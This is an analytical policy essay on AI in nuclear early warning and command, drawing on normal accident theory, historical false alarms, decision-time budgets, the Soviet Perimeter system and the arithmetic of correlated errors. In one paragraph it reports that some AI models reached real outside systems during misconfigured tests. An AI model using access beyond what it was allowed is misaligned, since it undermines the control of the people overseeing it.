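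The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many aimed to speed up adoption, while others required the Pentagon to write standards for its use of AI.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June for a stricter rule, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Its draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that military AI works under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In mid-October the Senate text was still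 a committee version, while the full House had passed its own bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the main understanding between rival nuclear powers. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the American law's language on human action to this position. The understanding does not cover AI that detects launches, interprets intelligence or drafts options for a leader. It also provides for no inspections, and software would be difficult to inspect without exposing military secrets. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp called the understanding "a valuable first step" but described progress among nuclear-armed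 states since their 2024 article as modest.

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing as well as executing a nuclear decision. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Public descriptions of it involve preset conditions and a duty crew, so it is older automation rather than learned software. Outsiders know very little about where, if at all, Russia, China, Britain or France uses learned components in its warning and command chain.

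### The case for adoption

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning and command point to weaknesses in the present system. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can read in a crisis, and Agahi argues that AI could help analysts find the important parts in time. The Defense Innovation Unit says existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that fly close together and keeping up with new threats. Better tracking would help officers judge what is coming and where it is going.

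The prospect of fewer false alarms is an even stronger argument for AI, because a false alarm is the most direct way for a warning system to start a war by mistake. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. Other software could learn a sensor's normal readings and alert operators when the sensor itself seemed faulty. Technical failures caused several past false alarms, and such monitoring might catch problems like the faulty computer chip behind the 1980 warning.

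Ageing equipment is another reason to consider AI. Software that predicts breakdowns could help technicians replace parts before they fail, and AI could find security flaws before an intruder does. In its 2025 act, Congress listed stronger security for communications and warning networks among the potential benefits. Keeping AI out also carries risks, since the existing systems have produced serious false warnings without it. A fair test would compare a proposed tool with the equipment and procedures it would replace, rather than with a perfect system.

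Critics accept many of these benefits but question their extent. Agahi notes that software may recognise a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A stricter filter for false tracks also reduces false alarms but raises the risk of missing a real attack, which is another form of the always/never problem. A lower false alarm rate is therefore an improvement only if the filter still detects real launches.

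In 1962, operators at Moorestown and Laredo mistook satellites for missiles. An ordinary program that checked a reliable list of satellite passes could have exposed both errors without machine learning.

AI models are hard to test. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described them as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and favoured repeatedly testing the people and the software together under realistic conditions. They disliked general arguments for or against AI because the risks vary so much between jobs. They considered using AI for research on ageing weapons relatively safe, and using it to support nuclear decisions potentially extremely dangerous. The risk of using it to combine data from early-warning sensors was harder to judge, because they thought this might make an accidental error more likely even as AI improved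 intelligence analysis.

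## How learned components can add unplanned interactions

Even without AI, a warning system can misread something that nobody planned for, as the radar station at Thule did in October 1960, within a week of starting operations.

### The moonrise alarm

The Air Force wrote its requirements for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in November 1957. According to Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radars had to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects. Ray does not mention the moon among the requirements. At Thule, four huge radars swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. Computers would estimate the path of any missile that crossed the beams and predict where it would land.

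On 5 October the rising moon reflected the radar signals. The station reported an object in the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. But the computers predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that Strategic Air Command also treated it as false.

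Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives a more dramatic version, in which the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. He notes that accounts differ on whether the staff stayed calm or nearly panicked. The two official histories support the calm version.

The original plan for Thule had included tracking radars, which would have helped reduce false alarms, but the Pentagon's spending limit delayed them. Builders started work on the first one that same month. Meanwhile, engineers solved the problem permanently by stopping the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Other false alarms came from vehicles near the radar reflectors, test equipment and satellites, and engineers found a separate remedy for each.

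The moonrise alarm had one main cause and engineers could soon explain it, so it was not a system accident. It is still a useful baseline for judging AI. The designers had written rules for the disturbances they expected, but they had not expected the moon. A learned component could be similarly unprepared for some disturbance, and that gap might be harder to find and repair.

### Perrow's signs of complexity in a trained model

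Learned components contribute most to limited understanding, one of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity. Developers can specify what such a component should do, such as ignore the moon, but they have no written specification for checking the criteria it learns in training. Partly for this reason, Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that AI systems meet all the criteria for normal accidents.

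Ordinary software also has faults, and Maas cited estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. These errors are often easier to correct than a learned model's mistakes. Retraining a model to fix one mistake can change its answers to other inputs, so developers then need to test the whole component again.

Developers would also have trouble finding suitable training data. States test missiles, so real recordings of single launches exist. Wainstein and colleagues report that an American radio detection system picked up 198 of 210 Soviet test launches in 1966 and 1967. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, with many missiles, decoys and jamming at once, so developers would have to simulate it. A simulation contains only what its developers thought to include. If they forgot the moon, for example, the model would train without it, and tests based on the same simulation would not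 reveal the omission.

Developers could run the component alongside the existing system for a year before anyone relied on it. This would expose errors caused by regular events such as moonrise, but not errors that arise only in war. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*. Civilian developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but military testers cannot fully reproduce what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise them.

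Both kinds of software can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but learned components sometimes make mistakes that no person would. Breaking Defense describes image software that confused a baseball bat with a toothbrush. Newer models are much better at such tasks, but their remaining errors can be hard to predict. Radar operators learn over the years how their equipment tends to go wrong, but they would have no such experience with a new model. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists both false alarms and missed threats among the possible risks of relying more on AI.

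A confidence score may not help with an unfamiliar input. If a model can only choose between "missile", "satellite" and "aircraft", it has no correct answer for the moon, but it may still give a wrong answer a high score. Wright's figure of 99.9 per cent, if accurate, shows that a system without machine learning could also give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

Perrow also lists indirect information as a sign of interactive complexity. Officers already infer a missile's presence from heat and radar signals, and a learned component adds another step if they see only its classification of those signals. In 1960, NORAD staff saw the highest alarm level but no predicted impacts. A component that combined the two into one score could have hidden the contradiction. Designers can avoid this by showing the separate readings beside the score.

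Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that once an uncertain classification appears on shared screens, people at several levels of command could use it as the starting point for their decisions. The argument is theoretical, and Vuletić offers no data on how often this happens.

Feedback becomes more likely when one model's output is another model's input. Suppose one model flags unusual activity at a missile base and a second then points more sensors at the base. The extra sensors will probably detect more activity, including harmless activity, and an analyst may take this as confirmation of the first report. Maas also discusses a possible "flash war", in which rival automated systems react to each other and escalate a conflict, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. This would require software to act without waiting for a person, and stated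 US policy rules that out for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Slower escalation is still possible if each side's officers respond to alerts from their own software.

AI has less effect on proximity. The vehicles at Thule would have disturbed the radar whatever software processed its signals. But a model that combines data from many sensors creates a similar connection between them, because a fault in one can change how the model interprets the others. AI can also create common-mode connections, for example when several models are trained on the same data. Maas points out that when the output is wrong, operators may not know whether the cause was a sensor, the training data, an enemy's deception or a computer virus.

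### Could AI make the system simpler?

The history of BMEWS also provides an argument for learned components. Engineers dealt with the moon, the vehicles and the satellites one at a time. After decades of such repairs, a warning program may contain hundreds of special rules, some of which may conflict in ways nobody has noticed. A single trained model could replace many of these rules, leaving fewer separate programs to maintain and fewer connections between them.

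Replacing many rules with one learned model can improve a system, especially if the model also replaces several programs that exchange data. But having fewer parts does not necessarily make the interactions easier to foresee, and the system may even become harder to predict. A model that replaces 200 rules still has to handle the same 200 situations, and engineers can no longer read how it handles each one or change one without risking the others.

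Designers could keep written rules for known problems and use the model for the rest. For instance, a table of the moon's position is easy to check and needs no training. This would reduce some risks, but every added check is another part of the system, and Maas warns that monitoring software and automatic fail-safes can themselves fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways.

The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* favours removing unnecessary complexity from the most important nuclear systems, along with any technology that engineers cannot ensure is safe. It describes the Pentagon as unlikely to do this. It also attributes accidents as much to poor management as to technical flaws, so simpler equipment would solve only part of the problem.

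Supporters of AI can also point to interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. Maas described the field as in its infancy in 2018, and researchers have made progress since then. Better tools could make models less opaque. They could show developers before installation that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the background noise of a particular simulator, and they could help investigators explain a false alarm.

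Interpretability tools would help less with inputs that nobody has thought of. Engineers could read the rules of the 1960 warning system, but nobody had planned for the moon. A tool might show that a model treats any large object rising over the horizon as a threat, but a reviewer would still have to realise that the moon fits this description. An explanation of one model also would not show how a dozen other models will use its output.

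Unplanned interactions are only one consideration in deciding whether to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that fears of accidental escalation are "not unfounded" but cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. A model that adds unplanned interactions could still be worth using if it prevents more false alarms than it causes.

### Errors that start outside nuclear systems

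Danzig makes a broader argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He starts from the US military's desire for technology superior to that of its rivals. Superiority may deter attacks, but it does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads to other countries, some of which will have lower safety standards, and this increases the number of possible interactions. Danzig concludes that "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Emergent effects are unplanned results of interactions between parts.

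His historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation had made war plans so intricate that, when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it was impossible.

Danzig also thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, which makes his prediction hard to test. Almost any accident would confirm it, from an embarrassing failure to a nuclear disaster. His advice is useful even if the prediction is too gloomy. He wanted the armed forces to design systems that limit the damage when they fail, plan for accidents as well as attacks, and agree with their opponents on reporting and contingency plans.

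Maas thought AI accidents were less likely when a slow human organisation has to act on a model's output, because people have some time to notice an error. He also thought they were less likely when everyone involved benefits from safety, as in health care, because people then have a reason to share what they learn. In his view, neither condition held in military competition. That seems too broad for intelligence work, where days or weeks can pass between a report and any action based on it.

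Shanahan is most concerned about systems close to the nuclear chain but outside it. In his 2025 article he argued that a small error in one model could have disproportionate effects once other models and people used its output. Leaders might not know that AI had influenced what they read. He considered large language models, the software behind chatbots, a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. He therefore wanted analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

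In a speech on 11 September, Shanahan said that the most serious risks might come from AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly takes actions for them, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

The last of these risks concerns AI agents, which act with little supervision. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached real outside systems during tests because the tests were set up incorrectly. The tests did not involve nuclear weapons, but they show how two conditions can combine. The configuration error opened a connection, and the models were capable enough to use it. With a less capable program, the same error might have gone unnoticed and done no harm.

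Shanahan's argument is plausible, but he describes paths that errors could take without estimating how often they would take them. Most errors in intelligence reports probably never come near a nuclear decision, because someone corrects them or they do not matter. The best public example of an AI error that went a long way through the military became known a week after his speech.

### The Chinese ship

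Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

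According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The public accounts do not explain why. The chatbot may have invented a detail or misread an ambiguous entry, or it may have expressed doubts that the analyst left out.

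According to Schuler, the analyst next had AI write up the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence work. Readers could not easily see that the central claim came from a chatbot, so they had only indirect information about its quality. Someone might have questioned the chatbot's answer sooner if the analyst had sent it in an ordinary email.

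The military then prepared to intercept the ship. According to the part of CNN's text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, discovered the chatbot's role and called it off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with this discovery, but CNN's text credits the officials. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

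The case does not meet Perrow's definition of a system accident. It was a near-miss, because the operation never took place. The path from a false report to a mistaken mission is also easy to foresee. Intelligence services dealt with false reports long before AI, and an analyst without a chatbot could have misread the same manifest. Once officials checked the evidence for the claim, the problem was easy to understand, and the process was loosely coupled enough for them to stop the operation even with aircraft in the air.

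But the case involved more than one error. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, the analyst accepted it, the standard format concealed its origin, and commanders began to act before anyone had checked the evidence. The format is the most relevant of these to Perrow's theory, because it is a small example of an unplanned interaction. Someone who uses AI to save time on writing does not expect it to weaken a later check, but here it seems to have done so. Local procedures may have made this more likely, since officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

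One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship on a false pretext could have caused a dangerous confrontation, but the two governments would still have had many chances to avoid war. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the report entered NC3.

If the same report had appeared during a serious crisis with China, officers judging an ambiguous missile warning might have taken it as a sign of Chinese intentions. They would have had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning, and probably no time to trace the report back to a chatbot.

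## How AI changes the time available to catch an error

Officials called off the operation against the Chinese ship because they still had time to check the evidence. In a missile attack, the time available to check would depend on how tightly the steps of the warning and command chain are coupled, and AI could loosen or tighten that coupling.

### Perrow's signs of tight coupling

One of Perrow's signs of tight coupling is that a process cannot wait. In nuclear warning and command, this applies mainly to land-based missiles in silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested in 2018, traces most of the time pressure to these missiles. An enemy would struggle to find submarines on patrol, and bombers can take off if there is enough warning. Silos cannot move, so with or without AI, the president may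 have to fire the missiles in them or risk losing them.

A fixed order of steps is another sign of tight coupling. Chambers and colleagues objected to the common description of a fast sequence from warning to options to launch. A president can always ask for more information or decide not to use nuclear weapons, and launching is not the default. Software could make the order more rigid, for example if an alert automatically opened a conference and loaded a set of strike options.

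Tightly coupled systems also have only one way to reach their goal. The United States could retaliate in several ways, since its submarines would probably survive an attack. But if the goal is to use its silo missiles, the only way is to launch them before they are hit.

A warning system's slack includes the people who can catch an error as well as the time they have to catch it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that a state that completely trusted its warning software might employ fewer watch officers. It would then have fewer people who might doubt a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

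Finally, designers plan most of the safeguards in a tightly coupled system in advance, and some of these work by slowing things down. Hays points out that designers made the electronic locks on nuclear weapons slow the process to leave room for human oversight. An engineer who wanted the fastest possible system might see that delay as a fault.

### A time budget

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, the American launch process takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. For the silo missiles, that leaves at most 28 minutes for everything else.

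Estimates of how much time the president would have to decide differ widely. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, put it at no more than 10 minutes, according to The Japan Times (2017). The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis puts it at two or three minutes at best. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis attributes much of the lost time to confirming that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm.

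| Part of the budget | Blair's estimate | Lewis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Launching silo missiles | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| President's decision | At most 10 minutes | At most 2–3 minutes |
| Left for detection, assessment, conference and transmission | About 18 minutes | About 25 minutes |

The last row subtracts figures taken from different sources, so it is only a rough guide. It also includes any safety margin before impact. Some of this time is spent briefing the president. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), advisers would describe the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for a response.

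A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive within minutes, which might leave no time for this procedure. Britain faces a similar problem with land-based missiles. The Independent gives a flight time to London of about six minutes from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and perhaps ten or more from the rest of Russia. But Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines, so a prime minister would not need to fire them before the attack landed. A short flight time creates tight coupling only if a government has to act before the missile arrives.

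### Where two saved minutes could go

Suppose AI cut two minutes from the processing of sensor data. If the president got both minutes, Lewis's two or three minutes would become four or five, and Blair's ten would become twelve. The saving would therefore matter most if Lewis is right. Two minutes might also be enough for an officer to phone a radar station and ask whether anyone was running a test.

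The warning chain's own procedures could use up the time AI saves. If the rules required officers to call the president as soon as an alert appeared, the call would start two minutes earlier, but the radars might not yet have confirmed anything. If the rules also limited the length of the call, the decision would simply come earlier. Planners might use the time to add options to the briefing, or cut staff because the software is faster. An adversary could also cancel the saving by moving submarines closer or building faster missiles.

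The BMEWS radars had a similar effect. Around 1960 they were expected to give about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. Officials could have limited their use of this time to checking warnings and protecting leaders, but the National Security Archive describes how the radars also began to make launch on warning possible. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner had already suggested that early detection would give the armed forces time to fire their missiles before an attack destroyed them. Better warning therefore created a new option, which officials could use only before the attack arrived.

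To keep the two minutes as slack, a government would have to reserve them for a particular purpose. It could, for instance, require a second team to examine the raw sensor readings before the conference moved on to strike options.

### Does automation remove slack or restore it?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that automation can tighten coupling because one action triggers the next at machine speed. Their paper is mostly about rule-based automation, but a learned component could have the same effect if it triggered the next step directly.

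After the Cold War, Russia removed the targets from its missiles, and the United States reportedly aimed its own at the ocean. Either country could reportedly restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds. A Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly switch back to its wartime target automatically. This default saves time for a leader who means to launch, but it also means a missile launched by accident could head for the United States.

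On the more optimistic view, AI can restore slack by making warnings earlier and clearer. Hays suggests that better warning data would allow longer conferences with more participants. Horowitz and his co-authors accepted part of this argument in 2019, since they thought faster processing could give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous information.

The disagreement is largely about which part of the chain is automated. Software that processes sensor data faster adds slack if a person still has to judge the result and can use the extra time, whereas software that links one step directly to the next removes a point where someone could stop an error. A single modernisation programme could have both effects.

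Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, distinguishes detecting an event from understanding it. Computers can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to work out what an opponent intends. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political signal or preparing for war.

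The Norwegian rocket alert of January 1995 shows the same problem on a scale of minutes. Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Detection was quick, and the Russians spent the remaining minutes working out what the object was and where it was going. They tracked it until they could see that it was not heading for Russia.

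Faster detection would have allowed a little more time to watch the rocket, and AI that predicted its path more accurately might have shown sooner that it was not a threat. But the most useful information was the Norwegian notice, which an ordinary message could have delivered to the radar station.

Phua also worries that governments, while still unsure, may raise their forces' readiness or send out more surveillance aircraft, which could start the feedback loop of alert and counter-alert. Faster warning could encourage governments to act before they understand the situation. Phua concedes that the 1995 alert and similar Cold War cases do not show that AI will cause such crises.

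Chambers and colleagues recommended gaining time by watching for signs that an adversary was preparing an attack. This could add hours rather than minutes, but it is much harder to do reliably. The Soviet Union tried something similar with a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears.

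Like software meant to recognise a large attack, a modern version would have no real examples to learn from. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green add that a country preparing to attack might look much like one preparing to retaliate. An AI system could flag unusual activity but would have little basis for identifying the reason for it.

### Confidence in surviving a first strike

In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that how much risk a state takes with AI might depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked first. A confident state can wait, so it has little reason to hand decisions to fast but unreliable software, while a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of an attack may accept more risk in exchange for speed.

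Horowitz sees this as one reason American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. His 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green identifies China as another possible case. Chinese officials were reportedly more afraid of missing a real attack than of reacting to a false one, and China was investing in AI partly to detect and respond to attacks faster.

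AI could also make a state less confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. An opponent might use it to track mobile missile launchers with drones or to look for submarines with networks of sensors. Horowitz doubts that this would soon make a successful first strike possible. A launcher can move while an attacker's weapons are on their way, and tracking submarines would require advances in batteries and underwater communication as well as in AI. But a nervous government might react to the possibility even if the technology did not work well.

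Trust in the technology also changes over time, and Horowitz divides this change into three periods. At first, people expect too much of a new tool and fail to check its output. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With more experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear warning, but too little trust can also do harm if officers ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm.

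Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when AI improves at a moderate pace, because a tool can then be impressive enough to use but still have serious faults. If AI improves very slowly, armed forces will probably not install it, and if it improves very quickly, its faults may disappear sooner. He adds that authoritarian leaders may favour automation because they do not trust their own soldiers to obey.

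He does not choose between normal accident theory and its rivals. If luck explains why no accidental nuclear war happened during the Cold War, adding AI is inherently risky. If planning and training explain it, the new risks may be manageable. In either case, he recommends teaching operators the limits of their software. He also proposes an agreement, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which rival states would share information about their autonomous systems.

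Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, admits that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. His theory would also be hard to test. Outsiders cannot measure a government's confidence directly, and if they infer it from how much the government automates, the argument becomes circular. Still, the theory identifies fear as a reason a state may choose tight coupling, which Perrow's chart leaves out.

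### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the best-known example of such a choice. Former Soviet officers described it in interviews after the Cold War. According to the accounts Horowitz and colleagues collected, it worked as follows.

1. Soviet leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, shaking of the ground and changes in air pressure.
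3. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

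Several of the former officers confirmed that Perimeter was active, but it is unclear from their accounts how automated it was. Others said that the Soviet Union had studied or even developed a dead hand but had never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. In most accounts, people in the bunker make the final decision. The system may still be active in some form.

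The Soviet Perimeter system tightened one connection by allowing a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications to trigger a transfer of launch authority without a new decision by the country's leaders. It loosened another by letting the leaders wait when a warning was ambiguous, because they knew that retaliation was possible even if they died. Former officers said that letting them wait was the system's purpose, which would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret from the Americans.

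Perimeter was also less vulnerable to false missile warnings than a policy of launch on warning, because it responded to explosions. Its sensors could still be wrong, and a real explosion could be an accident. If communications failed at the same time, officers in a bunker would have to decide whether to launch with very little information.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a defensive system and notes that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for a US version to deter a first strike. But Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a state could use automation to threaten others.

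### Experiments on automated threats

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. A leader might make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, which has no fear of the consequences. The leader would then benefit from removing the slack that gives people time to catch an error.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected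 a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

Members of the public each read one version. There were too few members of Parliament to divide into groups, so they read both versions in random order. The second experiment used milder wording than the first and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

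| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Support for NATO strikes despite the threat | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

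In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed NATO strikes when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Between 42 and 47 per cent supported the strikes in each version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia or how much they supported military spending and nuclear disarmament.

The results for members of Parliament are harder to explain. The politicians were less willing to defy the threat when it was automated, although they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to the public. The experiment did not test either explanation.

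The scenario also told participants that the system was definitely switched on. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to prove this, because outsiders cannot easily see what software will do. If an opponent did not believe it, the state would have taken on the risk of an accident and gained nothing. The experiments are therefore modest evidence that automated threats could work, and they do not show that any government plans to make one.

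### Launch on warning and AI

Long before machine learning, critics objected to the short time that launch on warning leaves for a decision. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts a Cold War dispute in which the physicist Richard Garwin thought the practice could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior official under President Reagan, condemned it. American silo missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended.

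It is less clear how far the United States depends on launch on warning. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) surveyed a long argument between critics, who believe that the United States and Russia have effectively adopted the practice, and defenders, who stress its value for deterrence. Chambers and colleagues support the defenders, reporting that several administrations have kept the option but had a policy of not relying on it.

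Chambers and colleagues also think a president would rarely feel much pressure to use it. If an attack threatened only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. The pressure would be high only if a huge attack seemed likely to succeed. They add that officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. That record is reassuring, but it gives little idea of how the system would perform in a war, when Chambers and colleagues expect confusion and misjudgement to be a greater danger than a false alarm.

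Launch on warning affects slack much more than computer speed does. Under launch on warning, the president has to decide within 28 minutes at most, and a faster program might save two of them. Without that policy, officers can wait, as NORAD did after the false report from Moorestown. Time can also be gained without AI. Chambers and colleagues particularly emphasize preparing senior advisers and protecting nuclear forces and communications so that a president has less reason to hurry.

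AI adds a separate risk when it gives leaders worse information or connects steps that people used to carry out one at a time. These problems can arise under any launch policy, but people are more likely to find them if the policy allows them to wait.

AI could also influence nuclear policy. Horowitz describes a situation in which AI makes conventional war so fast that a government fears defeat before it can make a considered decision. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. But he adds that nuclear planners already prepare for sudden conventional defeat, so they may not need to change their plans.

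## When redundant warning channels fail together

Officers who have only minutes to judge a warning rely heavily on dual phenomenology, the cross-check between satellites and radar. High-reliability theorists trust such redundancy more than Perrow and Sagan did, and much of the disagreement is about how often two channels go wrong at the same time.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a satellite channel and a radar channel each have a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one channel makes an error in the other no more likely, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A false alarm confirmed by both channels is therefore a thousand times rarer than a false alarm from one channel alone.

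Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a flaw in a program they share. Engineers call this proportion the beta factor. The chance of a joint error now has two parts:

- Errors from the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Separate errors that happen to coincide: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081

The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than before, although each channel is as accurate as ever. A third channel with the same weakness would almost eliminate coincidental joint failures but would not prevent those from the shared cause, so the total would fall by less than 1 per cent. Reducing the proportion of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the total by about 89 per cent.

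Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for the chance that two AI models both accept a false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With error rates of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1, the formula also gives about one in 10,000. When errors are this rare, independent errors would very seldom coincide, so even a weak correlation makes a joint error much more likely.

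### False alarms and missed attacks

The same formula works for missed attacks, but the error rates and the correlation may differ. Two channels might rarely raise the same false alarm but still miss the same attack because of the same decoys. Engineers therefore have to measure the two kinds of error separately.

The rule for combining the channels also affects false alarms and missed attacks differently. The table assumes that each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm over a harmless event, and the same chance of missing a real attack. In the "shared" columns, a tenth of each kind of error has a common cause.

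| Rule for declaring an attack | False alarm, independent | False alarm, shared | Missed attack, independent | Missed attack, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 530 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three channels | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 |

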